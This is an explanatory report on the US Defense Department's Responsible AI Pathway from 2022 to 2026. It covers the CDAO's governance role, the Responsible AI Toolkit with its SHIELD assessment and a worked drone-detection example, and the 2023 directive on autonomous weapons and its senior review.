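# How the US Defense Department carried out its Responsible AI Pathway, 2022 to 2026

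## The 2022 Pathway and the office that took it over

The US Department of Defense adopted the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway) in June 2022 to put its ethical principles on artificial intelligence into practice. The plan contains 64 numbered tasks, called lines of effort, each with a lead office. The department uses "Responsible AI" (RAI) to mean designing, developing, deploying and using AI in keeping with those principles, so that people can trust the systems. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) became responsible for coordinating the plan. It had been fully operational for three weeks when the plan came out. Since September 2025 the department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name.

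The plan covers a wide range of software. Craig Martell, then head of the CDAO, gave examples in his testimony to a House subcommittee, *How Federal Agencies Are Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2023). His examples were computer vision for understanding the surroundings, language processing for navigating the department's own policies, and algorithms that predict when equipment will need maintenance. The department had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress.

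### Five principles and six tenets

The principles date from February 2020. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted them on the recommendation of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers that had consulted experts and the public for 15 months. The reasoning appears in the US Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2020): the Constitution, the law of war and existing treaties already govern military conduct whatever the technology, but AI raises ambiguities of its own. The five principles are these:

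- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it came about, with data sources and methods open to audit.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for its whole life.
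- Governable: a system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves.

Some of these principles are easier to check than others. A tester can find out whether a system has a defined use and an off switch. But "responsible" and "traceable" both depend on the word "appropriate", and how much judgment or understanding is appropriate will differ between a maintenance forecast and a targeting aid, so somebody had to decide that for each program.

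Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary and the department's second-ranking official, began to assign that work in a memo of 26 May 2021, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (US Department of Defense, 2021). She reaffirmed the principles and set six priority areas, or tenets, under which the Pathway later grouped its lines of effort. In the table, a component is a major part of the department, such as a military service, a combatant command or a defense agency.

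| Tenet | Aim | Lines of effort |
|---|---|---|
| RAI Governance | Oversight and accountability, both department-wide and inside each component | 16 |
| Warfighter Trust | Training, and a testing framework with live monitoring and feedback from users | 10 |
| AI Product and Acquisition Lifecycle | Tools, policies and risk management from development through purchase and use | 9 |
| Requirements Validation | Responsible AI written into the formal statements of what a new capability must do | 4 |
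| Responsible AI Ecosystem | Cooperation with allies, industry and universities, and shared international norms | 12 |
| AI Workforce | Recruiting, training and keeping staff who understand Responsible AI | 13 |
| Total | | 64 |

Governance and workforce together account for 29 of the 64 lines, nearly half, so much of the plan concerned the department's own organization and people. Requirements validation, which takes place before anyone builds or buys a system, has four. These counts are a poor measure of importance, since one change to the requirements process could affect more systems than a dozen outreach projects.

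The memo also created the RAI Working Council, where the department's organizations were to coordinate. Hicks gave the military departments, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command and thirteen central offices, including the General Counsel and the Inspector General, 14 days to name a representative each. The representatives were to be colonels, Navy captains or civilians of equal grade. People at that level are senior enough to draft a plan and speak for an office, but probably not to commit its budget. The other combatant commands would get their own seat only if the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which then led the department's AI work, approved it.

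The council's main product was to be the Pathway, with practical actions, timelines and, where applicable, metrics. Hicks wanted the final version within 150 days, by late October 2021, but it came out eight months late, on 22 June 2022. Alka Patel, the JAIC's first chief of Responsible AI, left in October 2021 after 20 months in the post, and several weeks later the department announced that the JAIC would become part of a new office, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon names new chief of responsible artificial intelligence* (2022). These changes may well explain the delay, although the department did not give them as the reason.

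### How the Pathway works

The CDAO announced the plan in *Department’s Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022) as a route to a "trusted" AI ecosystem. The CDAO provides guidance and policy, and the components carry out the work. Each line of effort has a lead office in the CDAO, another central office or a component. CDAO officials described the arrangement to GAO as federated and collaborative.

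The plan assigned 64 tasks but left the components to identify their own people and resources for the ones they carried out. A service short of AI specialists would have to move some from other work.

Hicks's memo had asked for timelines, and the Pathway includes estimated ones for each tenet, according to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022). Two of the tasks with timelines fall to the RAI leads, the officials responsible for Responsible AI in each component. They had a year to send the CDAO their best examples of AI use, good practices, ways systems had failed and methods of reducing risk. Under line 1.2.3, they had six months, until about December 2022, to report "any perceived significant barriers" to meeting the Responsible AI requirements, including barriers in infrastructure, hardware and software.

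Suppose an Air Force program lacks the computing equipment to retest a model each time its developers update it. The Air Force's RAI lead learns of the problem, judges it significant and reports it to the CDAO, which can then check whether the Army and Navy have reported the same gap. If they have, the CDAO can offer a shared service, since its mission includes providing digital infrastructure to the components, or it can adjust its guidance and raise the matter in the Working Council. If only one program has the gap, the Air Force is mostly responsible for fixing it and has to find the money. Under this line, components must report significant barriers, but the expectation that someone will act on the reports is much weaker. The line also depends on candor, because a component that reports a barrier is admitting that it does not yet meet the requirements.

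All of this depended on people to write and receive the reports, and the Pathway's first lines of effort provided for them. Line 1.1.1 called for a fully staffed RAI office, line 1.1.2 for RAI leads in the components, and line 1.1.3 for metrics to track adoption. The Working Council was to get a charter defining its role after the drafting. CDAO officials told GAO that naming or hiring component leads was among the first lines of effort completed. The council's arrangements took longer to settle, and in October 2026 GAO was still recommending that the CDAO define roles and a meeting schedule for its collaborative forum.

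### The argument that trust speeds adoption

The Pathway's case for responsible AI (RAI) is as much about speed as about ethics. FCW quoted its sentence "The department's desired end state for RAI is trust". The next sentence warns that without trust, warfighters and leaders will not use AI effectively and the public will not support it. The reasoning is that testing, documentation and training show what a system does well and where it fails, so commanders and operators can rely on it as far as it deserves and no further. *The DoD’s Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit* (2024), a set of slides by Brooks, the department's lead scientist for RAI tools, calls this "justified confidence". On this view, safeguards cause little or no delay because people with justified confidence in a tool adopt it sooner than people who are guessing.

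The argument depends on hesitation being what holds adoption back, and there is reason to doubt that it is the only cause. Martell called data quality the CDAO's "foundational priority" in 2023, and described assessments at each combatant command meant to uncover cultural, bureaucratic and technical obstacles. Where the obstacle is bad data or slow purchasing, testing a model more thoroughly does not get it into use any sooner, and the testing takes time. The argument also depends on trust being based on evidence. An eager commander can adopt a system that nobody has tested properly, so an auditor can learn very little from quick adoption alone about whether trust in the system is justified.

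Officials close to the work treated its benefits as still to be measured. In a December 2022 interview, CDAO's *RAI Chief Diane Staheli* (2022), the new head of Responsible AI said that besides tracking completed tasks, the team wanted to know whether its work was having an effect. Sixteen months later, nearly two years into the plan, Matthew Johnson, then acting in the same post, hoped to gather "really good data" on how a requirement to show consistency with the principles affects mission success, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO shapes new tools to inform Pentagon’s autonomous weapon reviews* (2024). Johnson was speaking only of the requirement in the January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, and of mission success in general rather than speed.

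### The merger that made the CDAO

Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO in a memo dated 8 December 2021. (CDAO refers to both the office and the officer who heads it.) Federal News Network's *Pentagon to reshuffle leadership roles for AI, data, digital services* (2021) reported that the new office would absorb the JAIC entirely, as its "successor organization", and would take in the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists, and the office of the Chief Data Officer "in one form or another". Martell's testimony also lists the Advancing Analytics Office, which housed the data and analytics platform Advana. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise* (2025) reported that Maven was also merged into the office. Maven is a flagship AI project, begun in 2017, that finds and identifies objects in imagery and video.

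The office opened in stages. Hicks set out its mission in the US Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), a memo of 1 February. On 1 June it reached full operating capability, the point at which a military organization counts as complete, as Nextgov's *With New Hires, Pentagon’s AI Office Reaches Full Operating Capability* (2022) reported. The US Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022) required the CDAO to settle by the same date how its responsibilities were divided from those of other offices, and to record the division in a charter. The charter that replaced Hicks's founding memo, the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 5105.89* (2024), is dated 18 November 2024, so the office coordinated the Pathway for more than two years without a permanent charter.

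The CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department placed it under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. Direct access mattered to the Pathway because the CDAO, which could not order the Army to staff a line of effort, could take a dispute straight to the official who had signed the plan.

Responsible AI was a small part of what the new office did. Martell listed five functions for the CDAO: making strategy and policy, removing barriers to adoption, building shared infrastructure, spreading proven tools, and sending digital help in a crisis. He did not name responsible AI among them or among the five initiatives he described as the office's priorities, though he gave it a separate section later in his testimony.

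### The RAI Division and its chiefs

Within the CDAO, the RAI Division was responsible for this work. In 2022 it was part of the AI Assurance directorate under Jane Pinelis, alongside the testing and evaluation division, according to FCW. The slides by Brooks list four jobs for the division: to be the department's main technical adviser on Responsible AI, to oversee the execution of the Pathway, to coordinate the development of tools and guidance, and to bring the components together to recommend best practices. CDAO officials later emphasized adoption instead, telling GAO that the division's task was to speed it up by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and to remove policy and regulatory barriers.

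Diane Staheli took charge of the division nearly nine months after Patel left, in the weeks before the CDAO became fully operational. Staheli came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center, and had led research groups there on subjects including explainable AI and the robustness of AI systems. The CDAO says Staheli "spearheaded" the Pathway to publication. The document had been due the previous autumn and appeared within weeks of the appointment, so this presumably means Staheli got a long-running draft signed.

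In the CDAO interview, Staheli stressed the need to be "extremely specific" about who had to do what, and said the CDAO's own role was to synchronize and coordinate. The first priority was tools for program managers and senior leaders as well as developers. Staheli wanted a basic working set within a year, and this aim led to the Responsible AI Toolkit of November 2023. Staheli also described plans for a department-wide curriculum, a consortium of universities to encourage basic research, and an inventory of the department's AI, for which the team was already collecting data with an application on Advana. Staheli expected the Working Council to be "a key governance element" that would identify what was and wasn't going well, and promised a progress report the following year.

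Staheli later moved to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A profile by Constellation Research lists the toolkit's launch among Staheli's achievements at the department, which suggests that Staheli left in late 2023 or early 2024. By April 2026 Staheli was back at Lincoln Laboratory, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Diane Staheli, MIT Lincoln Laboratory* (2026).

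Matthew Kuan Johnson, a philosopher and cognitive scientist with a doctorate from Cambridge, came next. Johnson was acting chief by 20 February 2024, the date of the slides *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024), and was still acting chief that April. By July 2025 Johnson had become chief, according to CDAO's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson* (2025). Meanwhile, the acting deputy for policy's duties had come to include overseeing the department's approach to the ethical principles, according to CDAO's *Mr. John D. Turner* (2024).

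Johnson has been frank about the limits of the job. In the 2024 interview with DefenseScoop, Johnson, the acting chief, called the division's planned tool for weapon reviews a "voluntary, optional resource" but stressed that the reviews themselves were compulsory. The slides for the keynote *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, 2025) list three difficulties in vouching for an AI system: the technology moves fast, too few people have the right skills, and methods for aligning and testing AI are still young. Johnson proposed crowdsourcing, automation and drawing on several disciplines, all of which would help a small team do more.

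The division's work has shifted under Johnson. His official biography of July 2025 mentions guidance on generative AI. A later biography, the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, still calls him chief and uses the name Department of War. It adds AI assurance to his post and credits the division with leading the department's red teaming of frontier AI, meaning deliberate attempts to make the most advanced models fail or misbehave. Both biographies mention the toolkit, but neither mentions the Pathway, even though the division was set up to oversee its execution.

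## The Responsible AI Toolkit of November 2023

The CDAO released the Responsible AI Toolkit on 14 November 2023, within the year that Staheli had set as a goal. It is a public website with two main parts: a long series of questions for a team to answer as it builds or buys an AI system, and a list of software tools that can help with the answers. The launch notice, CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), describes a "voluntary process" and gives transparency as the reason for making the site public. The RAI Division built the toolkit with the Working Council and experts from universities, industry and government, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023).

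The toolkit addresses two of the Pathway's lines of effort. Line 3.2.1 called for a toolkit for people developing AI products, and line 3.2.2 for guidance on when to use it. The Pathway also called for separate toolkits for test and evaluation (line 2.1.2) and acquisition (line 3.1.1). CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* promised the acquisition toolkit, with standard contract language, "in the near future". Brooks's August 2024 slides still listed an acquisition version as work to be done. In September 2026, CDAO's *Responsible AI* page offered the 2023 toolkit and a later one for generative AI, but nothing for acquisition or testing. CDAO has apparently not published the acquisition toolkit. The status of the testing toolkit is less certain, since the office's testing staff could have issued something under another name. The 2023 toolkit covers testing only through questions and links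 to tools.

### A first version built from existing guides

The CDAO called the 2023 release a "minimum viable product", a software term for a first version with just enough features to be usable. Much of the content came from existing work. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, had written guidelines and worksheets for responsible AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, had published its AI Risk Management Framework, and the toolkit's questions use its terms "mapping", "measuring" and "managing" risk. The third main source was IEEE 7000, an engineering standard for handling ethical concerns during design.

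The RAI team also started from the principles and asked what kind of tool each phrase would require. CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?*, the toolkit's main guide, gives an example from the governable principle. To detect unintended consequences in object-tracking software, a team can use a tool that estimates the model's uncertainty or one that flags images unlike anything in the training data. Where the RAI team found no suitable tool, it had a gap to fill.

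Most of the 70 or so tools on the list were open-source products from outside the department. The CDAO did not endorse them, and staff still needed the usual software approvals before using one. The CDAO planned to replace many of them with tools made or bought for the department.

### The six steps of SHIELD

The questions form the SHIELD assessment, named after the initials of its six steps. Each item is labeled to show which roles are responsible (they do the work), accountable (they give final approval), supporting, consulted or informed, so a program manager doesn't have to know everything or track down experts for answers. The division of work below follows the guide's description of a formal program and the questions in CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*.

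1. Set Foundations. The future users and the official who owns the requirements start the work, with legal and ethics specialists. They look up what went wrong in similar projects, decide which laws and policies apply, and ask what the system is for and how much direct human control it needs. They record the applicable rules with their reasons, the limits of intended use, and the senior person who answers for the ethical, legal and safety risks.

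2. Hone Operationalizations. The requirements owner and acquisition staff turn the need into specifications that someone can measure, while data specialists examine the training data. They ask CDAO's questions about whether the data match the conditions of use, whether a false alarm is worse than a miss, and whether AI is suitable for the job at all. The main record is a worksheet of Statements of Concern. CDAO describes these as notes of a sentence or two, each on a risk or opportunity, with its estimated impact and likelihood. The team also fills in a data card, which describes the dataset.

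3. Improve & Innovate. The developers, or a vendor, change the system to deal with the concerns. They ask which changes would reduce each one, and whether they can improve the system beyond the minimum. CDAO's outline of this stage has only two tasks: to "instrument" the AI so that people can check how it behaves, and to update the documents.

4. Evaluate Progress (in the executive summary, "Evaluate Status"). Test specialists ask whether the system meets its targets and whether it withstands bad weather or sensor noise, deliberate attack, changing data and human error. Before deployment they repeat the test on the real hardware in realistic conditions, and someone trains the users and checks that the training worked. The results go into the Statements of Concern, the risk assessments and the model card, a summary of what the model does and how well.

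5. Log for Traceability. The program manager's staff set up incident reports and audits, and senior leaders review the results. Here CDAO asks whether users have a way to flag concerns, and what protections exist for whistleblowers. The team ends up with a failure log, complete documentation and a dashboard for senior officials.

6. Detect via Continuous Monitoring. Trained users watch the outputs, and the technical staff ask whether performance has worsened and whether the model needs retraining or retirement. They write up the lessons, which the next team is supposed to consult in its own first step.

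The toolkit labels some questions "gate". The CDAO recommends that a team answer these before moving to the next stage, but each project has to supply the measures and thresholds that would make a gate precise.

### DAGR, and fitting the questions to a project

The Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR) helps a team find the risks that SHIELD then tracks. It lists six kinds of factors to consider: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. It also gives an order for ranking AI risks: data, infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and model operation. The size of each risk depends on its likelihood and consequence. Johnson and Hanna explain in their slides that when AI systems are connected, the risk also depends on how much each system relies on the others. For instance, if a route planner takes its input from a vehicle detector, some of the detector's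 mistakes will affect the planner's routes. The CDAO intended to work with NIST in 2024 to expand DAGR into a full risk management framework.

Few people need to read every question, because the website can filter them by stage, role, ethical principle or discipline. A tester on a half-built project, for example, can see only the testing items assigned to testers. The CDAO suggests that a team joining partway through also check the earlier stages for anything critical it missed. A shorter version contains little more than the gates. A person working alone takes every role, including approving their own work.

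### A worked example

The following project and its numbers are invented. An Army office wants a model that detects vehicles in drone video, so that analysts don't have to watch every minute of it.

In the first step, the office limits the use to finding vehicles in daylight and requires an analyst to confirm each detection before anyone acts on it. In the second, a data specialist finds that only 5% of the training clips show wooded roads. The team writes a Statement of Concern: "The model may miss vehicles under trees; likelihood high, impact serious." It decides that a miss is worse than a false alarm and requires the model to miss no more than 10% of vehicles, both on open roads and in woodland. In the third step, the developers add woodland clips and have the model flag low-confidence frames.

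The testers then run the model on video containing 1,000 vehicles. It misses 48 of the 800 on open roads (6%) and 44 of the 200 in woodland (22%). The team set a separate target for each terrain, so the model clearly fails in woodland, even though its overall miss rate of 9.2% would have looked like a pass under a single target. The program manager approves the model for open roads only and sends the developers back to step three for woodland.

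In the fifth step, the team records the 22% figure and the restriction in the model card and leaves the concern open. In the sixth step, analysts check a sample of 200 vehicles each month. In January, with snow on the roads, the model misses 22 of them, or 11%, so the office suspends its use until the developers retrain it.

### Later versions and the generative AI toolkit

The CDAO has kept changing the questions. A second set, in CDAO's *RAI Toolkit*, has no date but corrects a grammatical slip in the first, so it is probably later. It adds questions on data privacy and on the security approval that software needs before it can run. It refers teams to a Joint Staff manual instead of DAGR for ranking risks, and no longer lists DAGR among the records to update after testing. It omits the suggestion to set up a procedure for ethical tradeoffs, changes "Design to Reduce Ethical/Risk Burdens"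 to "Design to Reduce Risk", and drops moral injury from the burdens on users and commanders. It keeps the questions about human approval and a check against the ethical principles. By September 2025, the CDAO had also renamed the product the "Reliable Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Toolkit" on its home page. The second set still gives teams most of the same technical questions, but prompts them less to think about ethics separately from risk.

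The generative AI toolkit, released on 11 December 2024, puts into practice a department memo on governing generative AI. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes it as sharing the structure and much of the content of the 2023 toolkit, with new or modified questions and 33 additional tools. It also has a prescreening guide, which helps users decide whether generative AI is the right technology before they start. That is a sensible addition, because the question of whether AI is suitable doesn't come up in SHIELD until the third of seven life-cycle stages, after the team has defined requirements and written up its concerns. The CDAO planned to merge the two toolkits in one web application, but its Responsible AI page still listed them as two resources in September 2026.

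### Evidence of use

No public figures show how many projects have completed a SHIELD assessment, how many stopped at a gate, or whether the assessed systems worked better. The CDAO may not have complete figures either, because people can use the toolkit without an account and its instructions explain how to save the answers on one's own computer. The newer home page recommends accounts and shared workspaces, which would make counting easier. An oversight dashboard for senior leaders to compare programs was still in development in August 2024.

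Outreach is better documented. The slides in Carnegie Mellon University's *Responsible AI* (2023) show that, two weeks after the launch, staff from the university's Software Engineering Institute ran a workshop for companies that wanted to work with the CDAO. The participants imagined bidding to build systems for screening job candidates, recognizing hostile forces, assessing health insurance risks or answering questions about veterans' benefits. They then tried the toolkit and discussed, among other things, what would prevent them from using it. The department also worked on a version for NATO. These activities show interest in the toolkit, but none of them shows that it changed a real program.

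Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news account of GAO's audit, reports that a Marine Corps respondent to GAO's survey said Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. A team there could still copy the public questions by hand, but it could not enter classified details into a public website or rely on the linked software. Johnson and Hanna had listed "high-side" (classified) versions as future work in February 2024.

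The Air Force answered that vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. This is a particular problem for SHIELD's second step, because a program manager who cannot find out how a company collected and labelled its data cannot tell whether the data suit the mission. The office can still test the finished model, as in the drone example, but it may not think to test conditions that the training data left out, because it won't know what they are. Contract terms requiring vendors to disclose this information would help, and the CDAO had promised standard contract language in its acquisition toolkit.

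### Whether a voluntary assessment is enough

The toolkit has no legal or policy authority, as the main guide acknowledges. A team can skip it, or fill it in and carry on past a gate. It can also change the threshold. The imaginary Army office, for example, could have dropped its woodland target after the test and reported the 9.2% average as a success. A manager under pressure to deliver has a reason to do this. The toolkit does not require anyone outside the project to check, so a determined manager would get a bad project through.

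The CDAO argues for flexibility on the grounds that projects across the department differ widely in use, risk and priorities, and that the people who know the work are best placed to set its thresholds. Brooks also warns that existing assessment processes can overwhelm a small team. Projects may also face legal and security reviews that, unlike the toolkit, have authority, as well as the weapon reviews under the January 2023 directive. SHIELD's records can serve as evidence in these reviews.

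These are good reasons to let projects choose their own thresholds, but they don't show that the assessment has to be voluntary. The department could require every higher-risk project to complete it and have an outside official approve each threshold before testing begins, and thresholds could still vary by project. The department would need staff to read the assessments, and teams might write whatever gets them approved. As things stand, the toolkit is most useful to teams that already want to find their own mistakes. For other teams, any power to stop a project has to come from outside reviews, and many ordinary AI projects never face a review as demanding as the one for autonomous weapons.

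## The January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons must undergo their own review under Directive 3000.09, which the department first issued in 2012 and which applies to every part of it. Two of the Pathway's lines of effort dealt with weapon reviews (Department of Defense, 2022). Under line 1.4.2, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy was to add guidance on the AI Ethical Principles to the directive, along with any extra information the reviewing officials would need. Under line 1.4.1, the CDAO was to send the deputy secretary a recommendation on whether warfighting systems in general needed a review against the principles. The recommendation was to cover gaps in the existing processes and the effect of a new review on schedules.

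The department carried out line 1.4.2 within seven months. Hicks approved a new version of the directive, which took effect on 25 January 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) includes the full text of all five principles and requires AI in weapons to be consistent with both the principles and the Pathway. Officials must verify this twice for weapons that need senior approval. This check is legally required unless a team gets a waiver, whereas using the Responsible AI Toolkit is optional.

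The CDAO does not appear to have published a recommendation under line 1.4.1. That leaves a gap for software that suggests targets to a person, because the directive applies only to weapons.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The Department of Defense defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find and rank possible targets, time the shot and guide itself to the target. The operator may select a group of targets, but it must be a specific group, such as a particular tank formation, rather than any tank of a given model. For example, a missile is semi-autonomous if a crew fires it at a column they have already selected, but autonomous if they send it to find and attack tanks in a valley.

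Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends partly on tactics. A homing missile that locks on to a target only after launch qualifies if its crew uses it in a way that makes the seeker likely to detect only the chosen targets.

An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator watches it and can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The weapon can fire without the operator's approval.

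Under the directive, every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate", and Liang (2026) noted in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase still lacked a clear definition. Other requirements limit how a program can interpret it. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request more input from an operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Reviewers consider human judgment across the planning and use of the weapon, so a commander could exercise it hours before a shot by choosing the place, the period and the type of target.

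The directive therefore does not require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, and it does not ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities policy and worked on the update, told Breaking Defense, a trade news site, that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". In June 2026, however, a defense official cited the directive to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The claim may be true of how American forces have used their weapons so far, but it is not in the directive.

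### The senior review

Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three top officials before formal development and again from three before fielding. The table lists the main things they must verify.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
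| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations of the weapon, its controls and its training show that people can exercise it |
| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, with monitoring for changes in data, use and surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests cover realistic conditions and show that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
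| AI | Plans exist to keep it consistent with the principles and the Pathway | Its deployment and use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Before development, the officials also check that the design and planned use account for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. The department defines "minimizing" failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job.

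For a major program, formal development begins at Milestone B, a decision point in the department's purchasing process. For other programs it begins after the preliminary design review. Much of the research is over by then, and a team may have a working prototype that it is reluctant to give up. The definition of fielding is stricter because it includes putting a prototype into operational use, so a service can't avoid the second review by calling the weapon an experiment.

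Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by engaging only materiel.
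- Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, as some jammers do.

Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review. Department guidance is also supposed to require each program to record why its weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding. If a change to an approved weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment takes it outside what the officials approved, the approval no longer applies.

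Any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive sets no test for urgency, does not say when a waiver expires and does not require the review to be held later.

The 2023 version includes a one-page flowchart that presents the exemptions as a few yes-or-no questions. The first question covers both weapons included in an earlier approval and weapons meant only for semi-autonomous use. If the answer to any question is yes, the program follows the ordinary purchasing rules. If every answer is no, the program goes to the senior review. If the officials refuse approval, the last box reads "Do not develop or field the system."

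A program manager who is still unsure can ask, through the service, the new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group. The group also identifies problems before a weapon reaches the senior officials. The policy office chairs it, and the other members come from the offices for research, acquisition, operational testing and legal affairs, from the CDAO and from the Joint Staff. The military services build most of the weapons but have no seats, which gives the group some distance from the programs.

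The CDAO also has duties outside the group. It monitors AI in these weapons and advises the secretary of defense on it, issues guidance on testing, and works with the research office on "concrete, testable requirements" for carrying out the principles and the Pathway. Without such requirements, the AI row of the table is only a general assurance. The CDAO has no vote in the review, but its superior, the research under secretary, is one of the officials who decide whether a weapon may enter development.

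### Three hypothetical weapons

A destroyer has a gun that tracks incoming missiles by radar. Once the crew switches it on, it fires at whatever meets its criteria, since there are only seconds to react, but an officer can stop it at any time. The gun is an autonomous weapon, but it is exempt from senior review because an operator supervises it and it defends a crewed ship against materiel. It would also be exempt on a deployed crewless ship if someone still supervised it. If the Navy wanted a mode for picking out individual people on a small boat, the gun would no longer be exempt and would need both approvals.

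Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. An operator sets a search area of 20 square kilometers and a two-hour limit, and the drone looks for one model of rocket launcher and attacks the first it finds. The drone is selecting its own target, because the operator has specified a type of launcher and not a specific group. No exemption fits, since the drone also attacks rather than defends and uses explosive force. The Army must therefore get approval before formal development and again before fielding, though officials could approve the drone without requiring anyone to confirm the strike. If the Army removed the search mode and made operators pick each launcher, the drone would be semi-autonomous and exempt, but keeping both modes would still mean a review. If the Army later retrained an approved drone to recognize trucks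 in cities, the new targets and surroundings would very probably require a fresh review.

The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, such as a tool that spreads through an enemy's air-defense network and decides by itself which computers to disable. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that such capabilities were already excluded in 2012. The law of war and the AI Ethical Principles still apply to the tool through other policies. By contrast, a jammer that blinded the network's radars would be exempt from the senior review but would still have to meet the directive's rules on testing and human judgment.

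### Differences from the 2012 version

The 2012 directive had changed only once before, in 2017, when the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) received updated titles and references. The main points of comparison with the 2023 text are these:

| Point | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 15 pages | 24 pages |
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels" | Same phrase |
| Wording of definitions | "Human operator" | "Operator", defined as a person |
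| Senior officials | Policy under secretary, acquisition and technology under secretary, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Policy under secretary, research or acquisition under secretary, Vice Chairman |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Those protecting crewed platforms and installations | Also those protecting deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Lost contact with an uncrewed platform | A semi-autonomous weapon must not go on to select new targets | No separate rule |
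| AI ethics | No AI principles | The five principles and the Pathway |
| Help with the procedure | No flowchart or working group | Both |
| Waiver for urgent need | Yes, except for the legal review | Yes, with no exception stated in the waiver clause |
| Cyber tools | Outside the directive | Outside the directive |
| Foreign sales | Existing approval procedures | Existing approval procedures |

Horowitz called the update "not a major policy change". The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* gives mostly routine reasons for it: changes in the department and the world over a decade, and a rule that directives must be reissued after a certain time. Most of the table supports this account. The two research and acquisition posts exist because the department had split one under secretary's job in two. The missing rule on lost contact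 probably matters little, because a weapon meant to start choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and so needs a review anyway. The legal review is still required, because a separate paragraph tells the services to conduct one and the waiver does not cover that paragraph.

The new exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed craft is harder to call a clarification, because it removes a group of weapons from senior review. That group will grow as the department buys more drones and uncrewed boats. The requirement to follow the AI principles is also new and adds work for programs.

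### Objections to the directive

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objected to the waiver, the secrecy around the review and the lack of any limit on proliferation. The directive's text supports much of this criticism. The deputy secretary alone can waive the entire review, and the directive does not require public disclosure of waivers, approvals or refusals. Foreign sales need approval, but under the same general technology security procedures as before, with no extra limit for weapons that choose their own targets.

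Defenders of the update reply that a usable procedure gives more control than a vague one. Advocates and experts made this case to Breaking Defense, citing the flowchart, the clearer wording and the working group as a central place to take questions. The argument has some force, because a program manager who can't work out whether a weapon needs a review may give up on a lawful design or decide that it doesn't need one and go ahead. But the argument covers only programs that come forward. It doesn't address the waiver, and outsiders still have to trust a process whose results they can't see.

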